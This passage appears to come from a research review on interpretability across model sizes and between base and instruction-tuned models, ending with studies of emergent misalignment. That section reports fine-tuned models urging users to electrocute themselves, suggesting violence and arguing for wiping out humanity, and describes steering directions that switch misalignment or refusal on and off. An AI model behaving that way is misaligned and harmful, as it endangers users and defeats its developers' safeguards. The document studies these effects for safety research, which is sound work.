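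The Pythia suite is about the most favourable place to look for agreement across model sizes, because it was built for comparisons. Every size has the same basic architecture and sees the same data in the same order (*Pythia*, 2023). Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared three models from different training pipelines, each using about a billion parameters per token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B, and OLMoE, which, like DeepSeek-V3, has routed MLPs. Xu selected heads by their attention patterns, ablated each group, and counted how often the right name was still the top prediction.

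Removing the previous-token heads cut accuracy from 90% to 8% in Pythia, but raised it by 6 points in OLMo and 26 in OLMoE. OLMo lost the most accuracy (32 points) when S-inhibition heads were removed, and OLMoE lost the most (18 points) when name movers were removed. In Pythia, removing the heads that looked like name movers did not reduce accuracy. The same types of head therefore recur across model families, but a head with the right attention pattern may not help the model do the task.

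Xu's results warrant caution because GPT-2 small, which Xu ran for comparison, preferred the right name in just 57% of the prompts, compared with 99.3% in Wang and colleagues' study. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. The weights are identical, so the differences must come from the prompts or the scoring. Xu did at least give all three models the same prompts.

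### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, applied circuit analysis to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, hundreds of times more than GPT-2 small. They studied how the model gets from identifying the right answer to a multiple-choice question to producing its letter. Smaller versions couldn't do this. Scored by letter, the 7-billion-parameter version got 26% of the questions right, about chance, and the 70-billion-parameter version got 68%. The study therefore tested whether the methods transfer to a larger model, but not whether a finding does, because there was no small-model circuit to compare with.

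The methods did well at locating components. Of Chinchilla's 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs, 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the direct contribution to the correct letter, and patching these 45 together recovered most of the model's accuracy. Some of the heads attended from the end of the prompt to the correct letter and copied it, much as name movers do with "Mary".

Working out what those heads represent was harder. Lieberum and colleagues thought the heads might track "the Nth item in a list", and compressed the heads' attention to three dimensions that seemed to encode this. The compressed version worked as well as the original on questions with options A to D. With random letters as labels, it recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With numbers as labels, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, though Chinchilla also did badly on those questions.

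### Heads that share keys and values

In GPT-2 and Pythia, every attention head has its own queries, keys and values. The head matches the current token's query against earlier keys and copies the corresponding values. While generating text, the model has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which takes a lot of memory in long conversations.

Grouped-query attention cuts the cost by letting several heads share one set of keys and values:

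$$\mathrm{head}_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_{g(i)}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V_{g(i)}$$

Here $g(i)$ is the group that head $i$ belongs to, and $d$ is the length of each query. If every head is its own group, this is ordinary attention, as *GQA* (2023) points out. Each layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads but only two key-value (KV) heads, so six query heads compute separate attention patterns over the same values. *Read Once, Answer Many* (2026) puts the memory per token at 28 to 56 kilobytes in two Qwen2.5 models, against 512 to 800 in CodeLlama models with ordinary attention. Most modern large models use grouped-query attention, according to *HydraHead* (2026), so a finding from GPT-2 has to hold despite this difference, among others, to apply to them.

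### Pythia against Qwen2.5

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that this design choice affects circuits more than model size does. Venkatesh compares three Pythia models, which use ordinary attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped attention. The tasks are the name task, copying from repeated sequences of random tokens, and completing facts such as "The capital of France is". For each task, Venkatesh ranked the heads and ablated them one after another until the model had lost 80% of its performance. The fewer heads this took, the more concentrated the circuit.

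| Model | Names | Repeated tokens | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Pythia-160M showed no measurable ability to copy repeated tokens, so its result there means little. Venkatesh concludes that attention type predicts concentration better than parameter count does, and that large deployed models may be easier to analyse than researchers assume.

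The results in the facts column are the most striking but also the least settled. The column covers only facts that all three models in a family know. When Venkatesh used every fact that a given model knows, the count for Pythia-6.9B dropped from 93 to 4. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, Venkatesh reports one ablation in the table but eight in the text, and uses the higher figure to argue for a sudden change between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

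### Six heads out of how many?

Raw counts are misleading when the models have different numbers of heads. For the repeated-token task, the counts work out as follows:

| Model | Ablations | Query heads | Share | KV heads | Share, if each ablation removes a new KV head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 22 | 384 | 5.7% | 384 | 5.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 28 | 1,024 | 2.7% | 1,024 | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 336 | 1.8% | 56 | 10.7% |
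| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 784 | 0.8% | 112 | 5.4% |

Venkatesh writes that Pythia's circuit becomes more distributed with scale, because the number of heads in it rises from 22 to 28. As a share of all the model's heads, however, the circuit shrinks by half. In Qwen2.5, the share falls by more than half between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Measured this way, the two families still differ by a factor of 3.2 to 3.6 at similar sizes, but the share also changes with size by a factor of more than two within each family. That is hard to reconcile with the words "not scale" in the paper's title.

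The last column is worse for the argument. Venkatesh explains in an appendix that ablating one head in Qwen2.5 removes the shared KV head, which disables all six or seven query heads in the group. Six ablations could therefore disable up to 36 of the 336 query heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, or fewer if some of the six belong to the same group. At the upper limit, Qwen2.5's circuits take up about twice as large a share of the heads as Pythia's.

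The name task looks similar, with two of 384 heads (0.5%) in Pythia-1.4B and one of 56 KV heads (1.8%) in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The gap is large by both counts only for the shared facts, where Pythia-1.4B loses 13% of its heads before it fails. The raw count may still matter more to someone who has to inspect heads by hand. But if "one head" means a group of six, part of the concentration comes from how heads are counted.

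### Is it the attention type?

The two families differ in much more than attention. Venkatesh acknowledges differences in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and says that isolating the cause would take models matched in everything except attention. The MLPs also differ. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists SwiGLU as the activation function, while Pythia uses GELU. On the facts task, Pythia received sentences to complete, while Qwen2.5 received questions to answer. This difference in prompts can't explain the results on the other two tasks, but the gap is largest on facts.

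Some of the study's checks rule out alternative explanations, but none of them separates the effect of attention type from the effects of Qwen2.5's other features. Venkatesh kept only names that are a single token, which removes the crudest effect of the tokenizer. The random sequences show that the pattern doesn't depend on names or meaning. Every model in a family was tested on the same facts, so an apparent effect of size can't come from some models getting easier facts.

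A second worry is that the ablation may break the model as a whole. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, the crucial head for names and for facts is in layer 0, the first layer, and everything later depends on its output. As a control, Venkatesh ablated a random head in a middle layer, which did no damage. For facts, ablating other layers did no harm in the 1.5B model either. So ablation doesn't always damage the model, but a middle layer is a poor control for the first one. When Xu removed random sets of five heads from layer 0 of OLMo, accuracy at continuing sequences such as the days of the week fell by 58 points on average, from about 80%, and the choice of heads made little difference.

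Venkatesh's results fit this reading. In Qwen2.5-1.5B the top head for names is also the top head for facts, and in the 7B model the two top heads share a KV head. The same head dominates for easy and hard facts, which Venkatesh takes as a sign of a stable circuit, but general damage would produce the same pattern. The ablations also set values to zero, which Wang and colleagues had avoided because later components may rely on a head's average output. However, the 1.5B model's logit difference went from 1.37 to −1.03, so the model clearly preferred "John" instead of just losing its preference for "Mary". That could mean that the ablation removed the mechanism for suppressing "John", or that a damaged model defaults to whichever name has appeared more often.

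The effect being removed was small to begin with in some models. On Venkatesh's sentences, the Pythia models had logit differences of 0.29 to 0.55, which means they gave the right name at most 1.7 times the probability of the wrong one. Xu measured a logit difference of 4.00 for Pythia 1B. Removing 80% of a slight preference takes much less than removing 80% of a strong one, so the counts for the name task may not hold on prompts that the models handle well.

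Venkatesh doesn't report a test on unrelated tasks, which would help. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports one on five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, using six tasks that include the name task. For most tasks, removing the task's circuit hurt performance more than removing a random set of components of the same size and kind. But removing another task's circuit hurt about as much, with an average difference of 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points depending on the method used to find the circuits. A circuit can therefore matter more than random components and still consist largely of parts that the model also needs for other tasks.

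The objection about layer 0 is weak only for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Its crucial KV head for names is in the last layer, too late for ablation to disrupt the processing of the sentence. Ablating it also turned a preference for the right name into a slight preference for the wrong one. In this model, a single KV head, with its seven query heads, probably does account for most of the choice between "Mary" and "John".

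## What instruction tuning keeps and changes inside a model

Comparing a base model with its own tuned version is cleaner than comparing Pythia with Qwen2.5, because the two versions share their size, architecture and pretraining data. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. It compares each base model with the developer's finished Instruct model and with a version that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example responses. The SFT version of Llama comes from a separate project, Tulu 3, so it and the Instruct model are separate attempts at post-training the same base model, not successive stages of one process.

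### Where facts are stored

To find where a model stores facts, Du and colleagues used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". After four worked examples, the model has to label the statement TRUE or FALSE. They patched hidden states from the true statement $s$ into the run on the false statement $\hat s$, one at a time. The score for token $i$ and layer $\ell$ is

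$$M_i^{\ell}(s,\hat s) = \log\frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})} \quad \text{after replacing } h_i^{\ell}(\hat s) \text{ with } h_i^{\ell}(s)$$

A high score means that the hidden state at that token and layer carries information that moves the answer towards TRUE. Averaging the scores over many pairs gives a map with one cell for each token and layer. The scores were highest at the subject ("Paris"), the object ("France") and the last token.

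Across seven datasets, the maps of Llama's base and Instruct versions had correlations of 0.981 to 0.998, and those of its base and SFT versions had correlations of 0.979 to 0.998. Correlations were among the highest on a dataset containing facts from the fine-tuning data, so the agreement isn't limited to facts outside that data. Mistral gave similar results except for a correlation of −0.08 on negated Spanish translations, where there was nothing for patching to restore because the SFT model already called false statements true.

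These correlations slightly overstate how similar the maps are, because Du and colleagues first rescaled each map to its own range and set everything in the lower half of that range to zero. The rescaling removes any difference in overall strength, and the zeroing removes weak effects. Even then, single cells in the Llama maps differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result is good evidence that the main locations stay the same, but it provides little evidence of how strongly the model relies on them.

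Du and colleagues also patched hidden states from each model into the other. States from the base model nearly always worked in the tuned model, but states from the tuned model often failed in the base model. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts usable and adds new ones. But a hidden state holds more than one fact, so the base model may have failed to use the patched state because of something else tuning had added to it, such as information about how to answer.

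### The direction for truth and the direction for refusal

For truthfulness, Du and colleagues looked for a single direction, using a difference of means:

$$t^{\ell} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{true}}|}\sum_{s \in D_{\text{true}}} h^{\ell}(s) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{false}}|}\sum_{s \in D_{\text{false}}} h^{\ell}(s)$$

This is the same method as for the Paris-minus-Rome steering vector, with all hidden states taken at the last token. The result, $t^{\ell}$, can serve as a steering vector or as a probe that classifies a new statement by how far its hidden state points in that direction.

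The base model's direction worked in Llama Instruct for both probing and steering. Du and colleagues computed the direction on five datasets and tested it on a sixth, repeating this so that each dataset was the test set once. On the hidden states of Llama Instruct, the base model's probe was between 2.3 percentage points worse and 3.8 points better than the Instruct model's own probe. For steering, they measured how far the added vector shifted the model between TRUE and FALSE, as a share of the largest possible shift. On statements about cities, this share was 0.90 with the base model's direction and 0.88 with the Instruct model's own. The gap was at most 0.04 on every dataset.

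They derived a refusal direction in the same way, from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. The base model's direction had very low cosine similarity to those of the tuned models. On its own, this would be weak evidence that the directions work differently, because *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports several refusal directions that differ geometrically but act like a single control. Adding any of them made the model refuse more often, and they differed mostly in the style of refusal they produced.

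Du and colleagues therefore tested the effect on behaviour too. They added each direction while Llama was answering harmless requests, and counted the answers that began with a phrase such as "I can't":

| Direction added | Base model | SFT model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| From the base model | 59% | 85% | 8% |
| From the SFT model | – | 100% | 98% |
| From the Instruct model | – | – | 100% |

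On harmless requests, the base direction had almost no effect in the Instruct model. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction, and they report the same for small Qwen and Gemma models. But the 85% in the SFT column doesn't fit that conclusion well, because the base direction still worked on harmless requests in the SFT model.

Post-training also did not create refusal from nothing. The base model opened 21% of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal phrase, and Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which a tuned model's refusal direction also worked in the base model. Refusal transferred more reliably from tuned to base, the opposite of the pattern for facts, where hidden states transferred from base to tuned but often failed in reverse.

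### Confidence

Post-trained models often differ from their base models in how much probability they give to their chosen token. One candidate explanation is a group of units in the last MLP called entropy neurons. These have large output weights but hardly change the ranking of the possible next tokens. They make the whole distribution sharper or flatter, much as a temperature setting does. Du and colleagues identified them by how evenly a neuron's output weights $w$ affect the vocabulary:

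$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w) = \mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{W_U\, w}{\lVert W_U\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}\right)$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the last hidden state into logits, with its norm taken row by row. Among the quarter of neurons with the largest weights, the researchers picked the ten with the lowest variance. The base and tuned models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar values, so changes in these neurons' weights don't explain the change in confidence. The neurons could still fire more or less strongly after tuning, which a comparison of weights wouldn't detect.

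### Do autoencoders trained on base models still work?

Sparse autoencoders take a lot of compute to train, so it would help if one trained on a base model also worked on its tuned version. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this on the middle layer of Mistral-7B in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*. They replaced the chat model's hidden states with an autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. On a scale where 0% is the damage from setting the hidden states to zero and 100% is no damage, the base model's autoencoder scored 98.85% and one trained on the chat model scored 99.01%.

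The gap was wider in explained variance, with the base autoencoder explaining 60.9% of the variance in the chat model's hidden states and the chat autoencoder 69.2%. Both results exclude the under 1% of tokens that have extremely large hidden states. With those included, the base autoencoder explained only 32.2%. Further training on 5 million tokens raised this to 65.4%, whereas training from scratch had taken 800 million tokens. Transfer failed on the first Gemma 2B model, whose weights had changed unusually much during tuning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* likewise concluded that transfer depends on the model and the fine-tuning process.

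Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, repeated the test on six pairs of models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, changing the text first and then the model. Moving from web text to conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3%, so most of the increase came from the kind of text. Qwen2.5 showed hardly any increase, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the many conversations in its pretraining data. The finding may also extend to diffusion language models, which fill in masked words over several steps. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, report that features in these models stay stable through post-training.

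Developers have since made different choices about which models to cover. Google DeepMind gave less attention to chat models in the first Gemma Scope (2024), its collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) started from the base models' autoencoders and trained them further on the chat models' own responses, for every Gemma 3 size from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven models, six of them base models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained new autoencoders directly on instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, because these are closer to what people use.

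### What a low reconstruction error can hide

An autoencoder can reconstruct a chat model's hidden states well and still miss the features that make it a chat model, because reconstruction error is averaged over all tokens and directions. Suppose a feature is active on one token in a hundred and accounts for 5% of the variance on those tokens. An autoencoder that missed it completely would explain only 0.05 percentage points less of the total variance, far less than the gaps researchers accept when they call transfer successful.

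An autoencoder can miss chat behaviour, such as refusal, even if it was trained on the right model. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a follow-up on a small Qwen chat model, compared two autoencoders trained on the same model but on different text. The one trained on web text could not express the refusal direction as a combination of a few features, but the one trained on conversations could. The post suggests that the relevant concepts were either missing from the first autoencoder's dictionary or split across many entries. The new Qwen3 autoencoders may have the same weakness because they were trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

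Galichin and colleagues found a related problem in Gemma-2-2B. They chose the 64 features from a base autoencoder that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model, and tried to rebuild the chat model's refusal direction from them. The closest reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 0.51 to that direction. When they chose the features by their activity in the base model instead, the similarity was 0.34, and the two sets of 64 shared only five features.

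From this and other tests, they argue that tuning creates few new features and mostly changes when existing ones fire. On tokens where the two models' hidden states differed clearly, the models shared only 10 to 50% of their active features, though the dictionary still reconstructed both states. The argument is convincing for much of what changes, but a cosine similarity of 0.51 means the 64 features account for about a quarter of the refusal direction ($0.51^2 \approx 0.26$), and the rest could be new.

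### One dictionary for two models

Training one autoencoder on each model and comparing the dictionaries doesn't work well for finding new features, because dictionaries differ even without any tuning. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* trained autoencoders on the same part of Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, and only 30% of their features matched.

A crosscoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, avoids this by learning one dictionary for both models. Each feature $j$ has a single activity $f_j$ but two directions, one per model. Leaving out constant terms:

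$$\tilde h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

If $d_j^{\text{base}}$ shrinks to zero in training, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model. Researchers found many such features with the first crosscoders and took them to be concepts the model had learned in tuning.

Most of them were artefacts, according to Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They traced the problem to the penalty that keeps the dictionary sparse:

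$$\sum_j f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

This penalty can make a shared concept look chat-only in two ways. If a concept is present but weak in the base model, shrinking $d_j^{\text{base}}$ to zero may reduce the penalty by more than it increases the error. The penalty is also the same for one shared feature as for a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that fire together, so training doesn't favor the shared one. To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues checked how well the chat direction of each supposedly chat-only feature explained the base model's hidden states. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features labeled chat-only failed the check.

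Their remedy is to drop the penalty and allow a fixed number of active features per batch of text. A shared feature then counts once toward that number, while a pair of separate features counts twice. Most of the remaining chat-only features were genuine, and many were easy to interpret. They include features that respond to harmful requests, stereotypes, a user's false statement, the requested length of an answer, and questions about the model's emotions.

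Minder and colleagues then added chat features to the base model's hidden states and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They ranked 3,176 features by how specific each was to the chat model. Over the first nine tokens measured, adding the top half of the features closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, while adding the bottom half closed 6%. The same ranking was useless with the old penalty.

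About 40% of the chat-only features fire mainly on the chat template's special markers. Copying the chat model's hidden states at those markers alone brought the predictions at least as close to the chat model's as adding the top half of the features did. Someone who studies a tuned model without its chat template will therefore miss much of what tuning changed.

Even the improved crosscoder leaves out much of what affects the chat model's predictions. Over whole responses, the part of the hidden states it failed to reconstruct mattered slightly more than the part it reconstructed. It also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now activates in other contexts, so it doesn't show whether Galichin and colleagues are right.

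### Instruction vectors

Instruction tuning is mainly meant to make models follow instructions. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) studied this ability in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, comparing base models with two kinds of post-trained version. They gave a model the same animal with different instructions, such as to name its typical colour or state whether it can fly. Then they replaced the instruction with a filler token and patched in the hidden state from the instruction's last token. This often made the right answer more likely, so the model had already summarised the instruction before it reached the animal. They call these summaries instruction vectors.

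A linear probe could tell which task an instruction vector stood for with over 98% accuracy, even when the wording varied. The usual expectation would be that their effects simply add up as well. They did not. Patching two layers together, such as layers 3 and 7 for the flying task, improved the answer's rank by more than the sum of the two separate effects:

$$f(x_i \cup x_j) > f(x_i) + f(x_j)$$

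Patching one layer at a time would therefore underestimate both. The rank measure exaggerates this, since moving from second to first counts for more than moving from tenth to ninth, but Bigoulaeva and colleagues saw the same pattern in the logits. The significance tests are less convincing because they covered only the ten layer pairs with the largest joint effect on each task, and that selection favours pairs whose joint effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects.

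To see what the vectors do, Bigoulaeva and colleagues traced which attention heads connect the end of the instruction to the answer in the 1-billion-parameter models. In the first few layers, the heads were nearly the same for different tasks. In later layers they differed, as if the instruction vector selected which circuit would process the animal. The base model builds the same vectors, but the researchers conclude that only tuning lets those vectors select a circuit.

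### Does what pretraining built persist?

These results suggest that what a model learns in pretraining, such as stored facts, the truthfulness direction and most autoencoder features, tends to persist after post-training. They also suggest that what post-training adds, such as Llama Instruct's refusal direction and the genuine chat-only features, has to be studied in the tuned model.

The rule is hard to apply because it requires knowing when a model learned something. The base model already refuses some requests, even though refusal looks like a product of post-training. *Qwen-Scope* follows earlier work in describing refusal training as linking a particular action to a concept of harm that the model already has. If Qwen's pretraining data contains many conversations, Qwen's base models have already learned some of what another developer adds in post-training.

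Instruction vectors are a better test because the rule makes a clear prediction about them. They are already present in the base model, which we would not expect if tuning had built the ability to follow instructions. Tuning changes their effect. Gao and Gao found something similar in Qwen3-4B, where the heads they had identified in the base model still had most of the effect after tuning, but the effect was much stronger. A claim about what a base model represents is therefore probably safer to carry over to the tuned model than a claim about when a representation becomes active or what it makes the model do. Both kinds of claim need rechecking for refusal, and confidence remains unexplained in both respects.

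Even the safer kind of claim may not hold for larger models or for agents. The comparisons of facts, truthfulness and refusal used models with at most 9 billion parameters, and transfer can fail when tuning changes the weights enough, as it did in the first Gemma 2B. Developers now train agents with long runs of reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, which could change a model more than the tuning in these studies did.

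## Bad behaviour learned from training data, across model sizes

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. They called this effect emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. When asked questions that had nothing to do with programming, the tuned model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for wiping out humanity. Models trained on secure code did not do this.

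How often the tuned model gives misaligned answers depends on the questions. In the original study, it did so 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards for their interesting results, but only 6% of the time on 48 preregistered questions (cited in Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*).

Researchers usually have another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold helps exclude confused answers, which can look malicious when training on bad data has simply damaged the model.

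### Reproducing the effect in small models

OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4o's weights, so outside researchers can't study its internals. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner et al., 2025) looks for the simplest setting that shows the same effect, much as biologists study fruit flies. It uses datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous extreme-sports recommendations, all generated by other language models.

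*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) summarises evidence that the effect appears in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. A model with 14 billion gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying 99% coherent, so general damage to the model can't explain much of the effect. Turner and colleagues produced it with just a single rank-1 adapter, a very small trainable addition to one weight matrix.

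In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same three datasets and raised the coherence threshold to 70. The misalignment rates were 26.8% after training on medical advice, 34.5% after financial advice and 27.3% after sports advice.

One clear case in a small model is enough to show that emergent misalignment doesn't require a large one, and these reproductions provide it. But Turner and colleagues changed the training data as well as the model, so we can't conclude from these results that a 3-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o become misaligned for the same reason.

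The original insecure code has much less effect on small models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on this code, and the models' average misalignment rate on Betley and colleagues' eight questions was 0.00. Narrow training on bad examples can cause broad bad behaviour in both large and small models, but the specific result about code mostly doesn't carry over to small ones.

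Rates in small models don't reliably predict rates in large ones either. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study by Chua and colleagues in which training on medical data made about 42% of Qwen3-32B's answers misaligned, but at most 9% of the 8-billion-parameter version's. The smaller model's rate is well below what Haseeb and Tahir got from a model less than half its size, so the training recipe and the questions may matter as much as size.

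### Does the effect grow with size?

Schreiber and Goldstein tested GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The DeepSeek-V3.1 copy trained on secure code continued with "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

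Only two open models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters), became significantly more misaligned with both random seeds. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and the amount of misalignment was 0.67. All 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, and the correlation with size was higher, at 0.90.

Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. They trained each of their eight models on 13 datasets with one recipe and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. If $r$ is the rate of a behaviour before training and $r'$ the rate afterwards, the shift is

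$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means the model now always shows the behaviour. They excluded incoherent answers and questions from the same domain as the training data, and tested separately whether the model had lost general ability. Here are the averages, with the models in order of size:

| Model | Average shift | Change in capability (points) |
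|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.22 | +1.3 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | −6.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | +0.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | +0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | −1.7 |

Ministral's high score may be partly due to its loss of ability. The two newest models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, changed least, which is encouraging but hard to interpret. Domingues and colleagues suspect that Qwen3.8-27B changed little because their training adapters modified attention in only 16 of its 64 layers. Gemma-4-31B changed little on average, but it shifted by 0.43 on deception. Each result comes from a single training run.

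The two studies are compatible, because the correlation in the first comes mainly from models above 200 billion parameters, and the largest model in the second has 70 billion. Size may well matter above 200 billion, but the evidence is thin. The first study includes only about four models that large, counting GPT-4o, whose size is an outside estimate, and two of the four are DeepSeek-V3.1 and its base model.

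*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) made a cleaner comparison across six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. After repeated training on their own outputs, misalignment on harmful requests increased more in the larger models. However, the smaller models were more compliant to begin with, so they had less room to get worse. Domingues and colleagues' formula corrects for this, and in their study Qwen3-8B shifted slightly more than Qwen3-32B. Even within one family, the trend with size may depend on what caused the misalignment and how researchers measured it.

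### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues work at OpenAI and could look inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder on hidden states from the middle layer, using pretraining text, and applied it to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad data. Their search had three steps:

1. They ran both versions on 44 prompts and picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose average activity had risen most.
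2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each feature and kept the ten that most strongly caused misaligned answers without making it too incoherent.
3. They steered the misaligned models away from each of the ten, which reduced misalignment.

The strongest feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others respond to sarcasm. In their main comparison, the increase in the toxic-persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The feature also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the model gave any misaligned answers in the tests.

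Their explanation is that a model learns many characters during pretraining, including unpleasant ones. Bad advice is more likely to come from an unpleasant character, so training on it strengthens that character, and the model starts to show the character's other behaviour too. This fits Galichin and colleagues' argument that tuning mostly changes when existing features fire. There is also some evidence in the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini, which sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" after reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers.

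### The same mechanism or only the same behaviour?

In small models, researchers have mostly found directions by taking a difference of means, as Du and colleagues did for truth and refusal. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo and colleagues (2025) took the difference between mean activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Adding the resulting direction made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made several misaligned models behave better, including models trained on other data.

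Haseeb and Tahir then looked for the attention heads that contribute to such a direction in Qwen2.5-3B. Three heads were among the top five for all three datasets. When the researchers replaced the output of each tuned model's top five heads with that of the original model, misalignment fell:

| Training data | Before replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
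| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The effect is large for finance and sports, though the test used only nine prompts.

Both accounts involve a direction in the hidden states that can increase or reduce misalignment, but many different mechanisms could produce this similarity. Nobody has traced the toxic-persona feature to particular heads in GPT-4o, and the three heads in Qwen were found in models trained only on advice.

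The accounts may differ on code. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, using both advice and insecure code as training data. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar (mean cosine similarity 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. In GPT-4o, by contrast, the toxic-persona feature became more active after training on either advice or insecure code.

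These results may be compatible. A difference-of-means direction includes everything that differs between two sets of answers, such as topic and style, while an autoencoder feature is meant to isolate one part of that difference. Two such directions could therefore be nearly perpendicular and still share a small persona component. Testing this would require looking for that component in an open model trained on code.

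Li and colleagues also object to the persona explanation itself. They found that tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts whose hidden states in the base model were close to those of the training data. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. Models that were simply told to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, similarly report that activations from before the narrow training can predict alignment scores afterwards.

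This is good evidence against a character that takes over completely, whatever the question. The −0.73 is somewhat inflated, since it comes from the best layer and from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts. The evidence is weaker against OpenAI's account, in which different training data activate different mixtures of persona features. The small and large models share a behaviour and a similar means of controlling it, but researchers haven't yet shown that they share a mechanism.

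### Do the remedies carry over?

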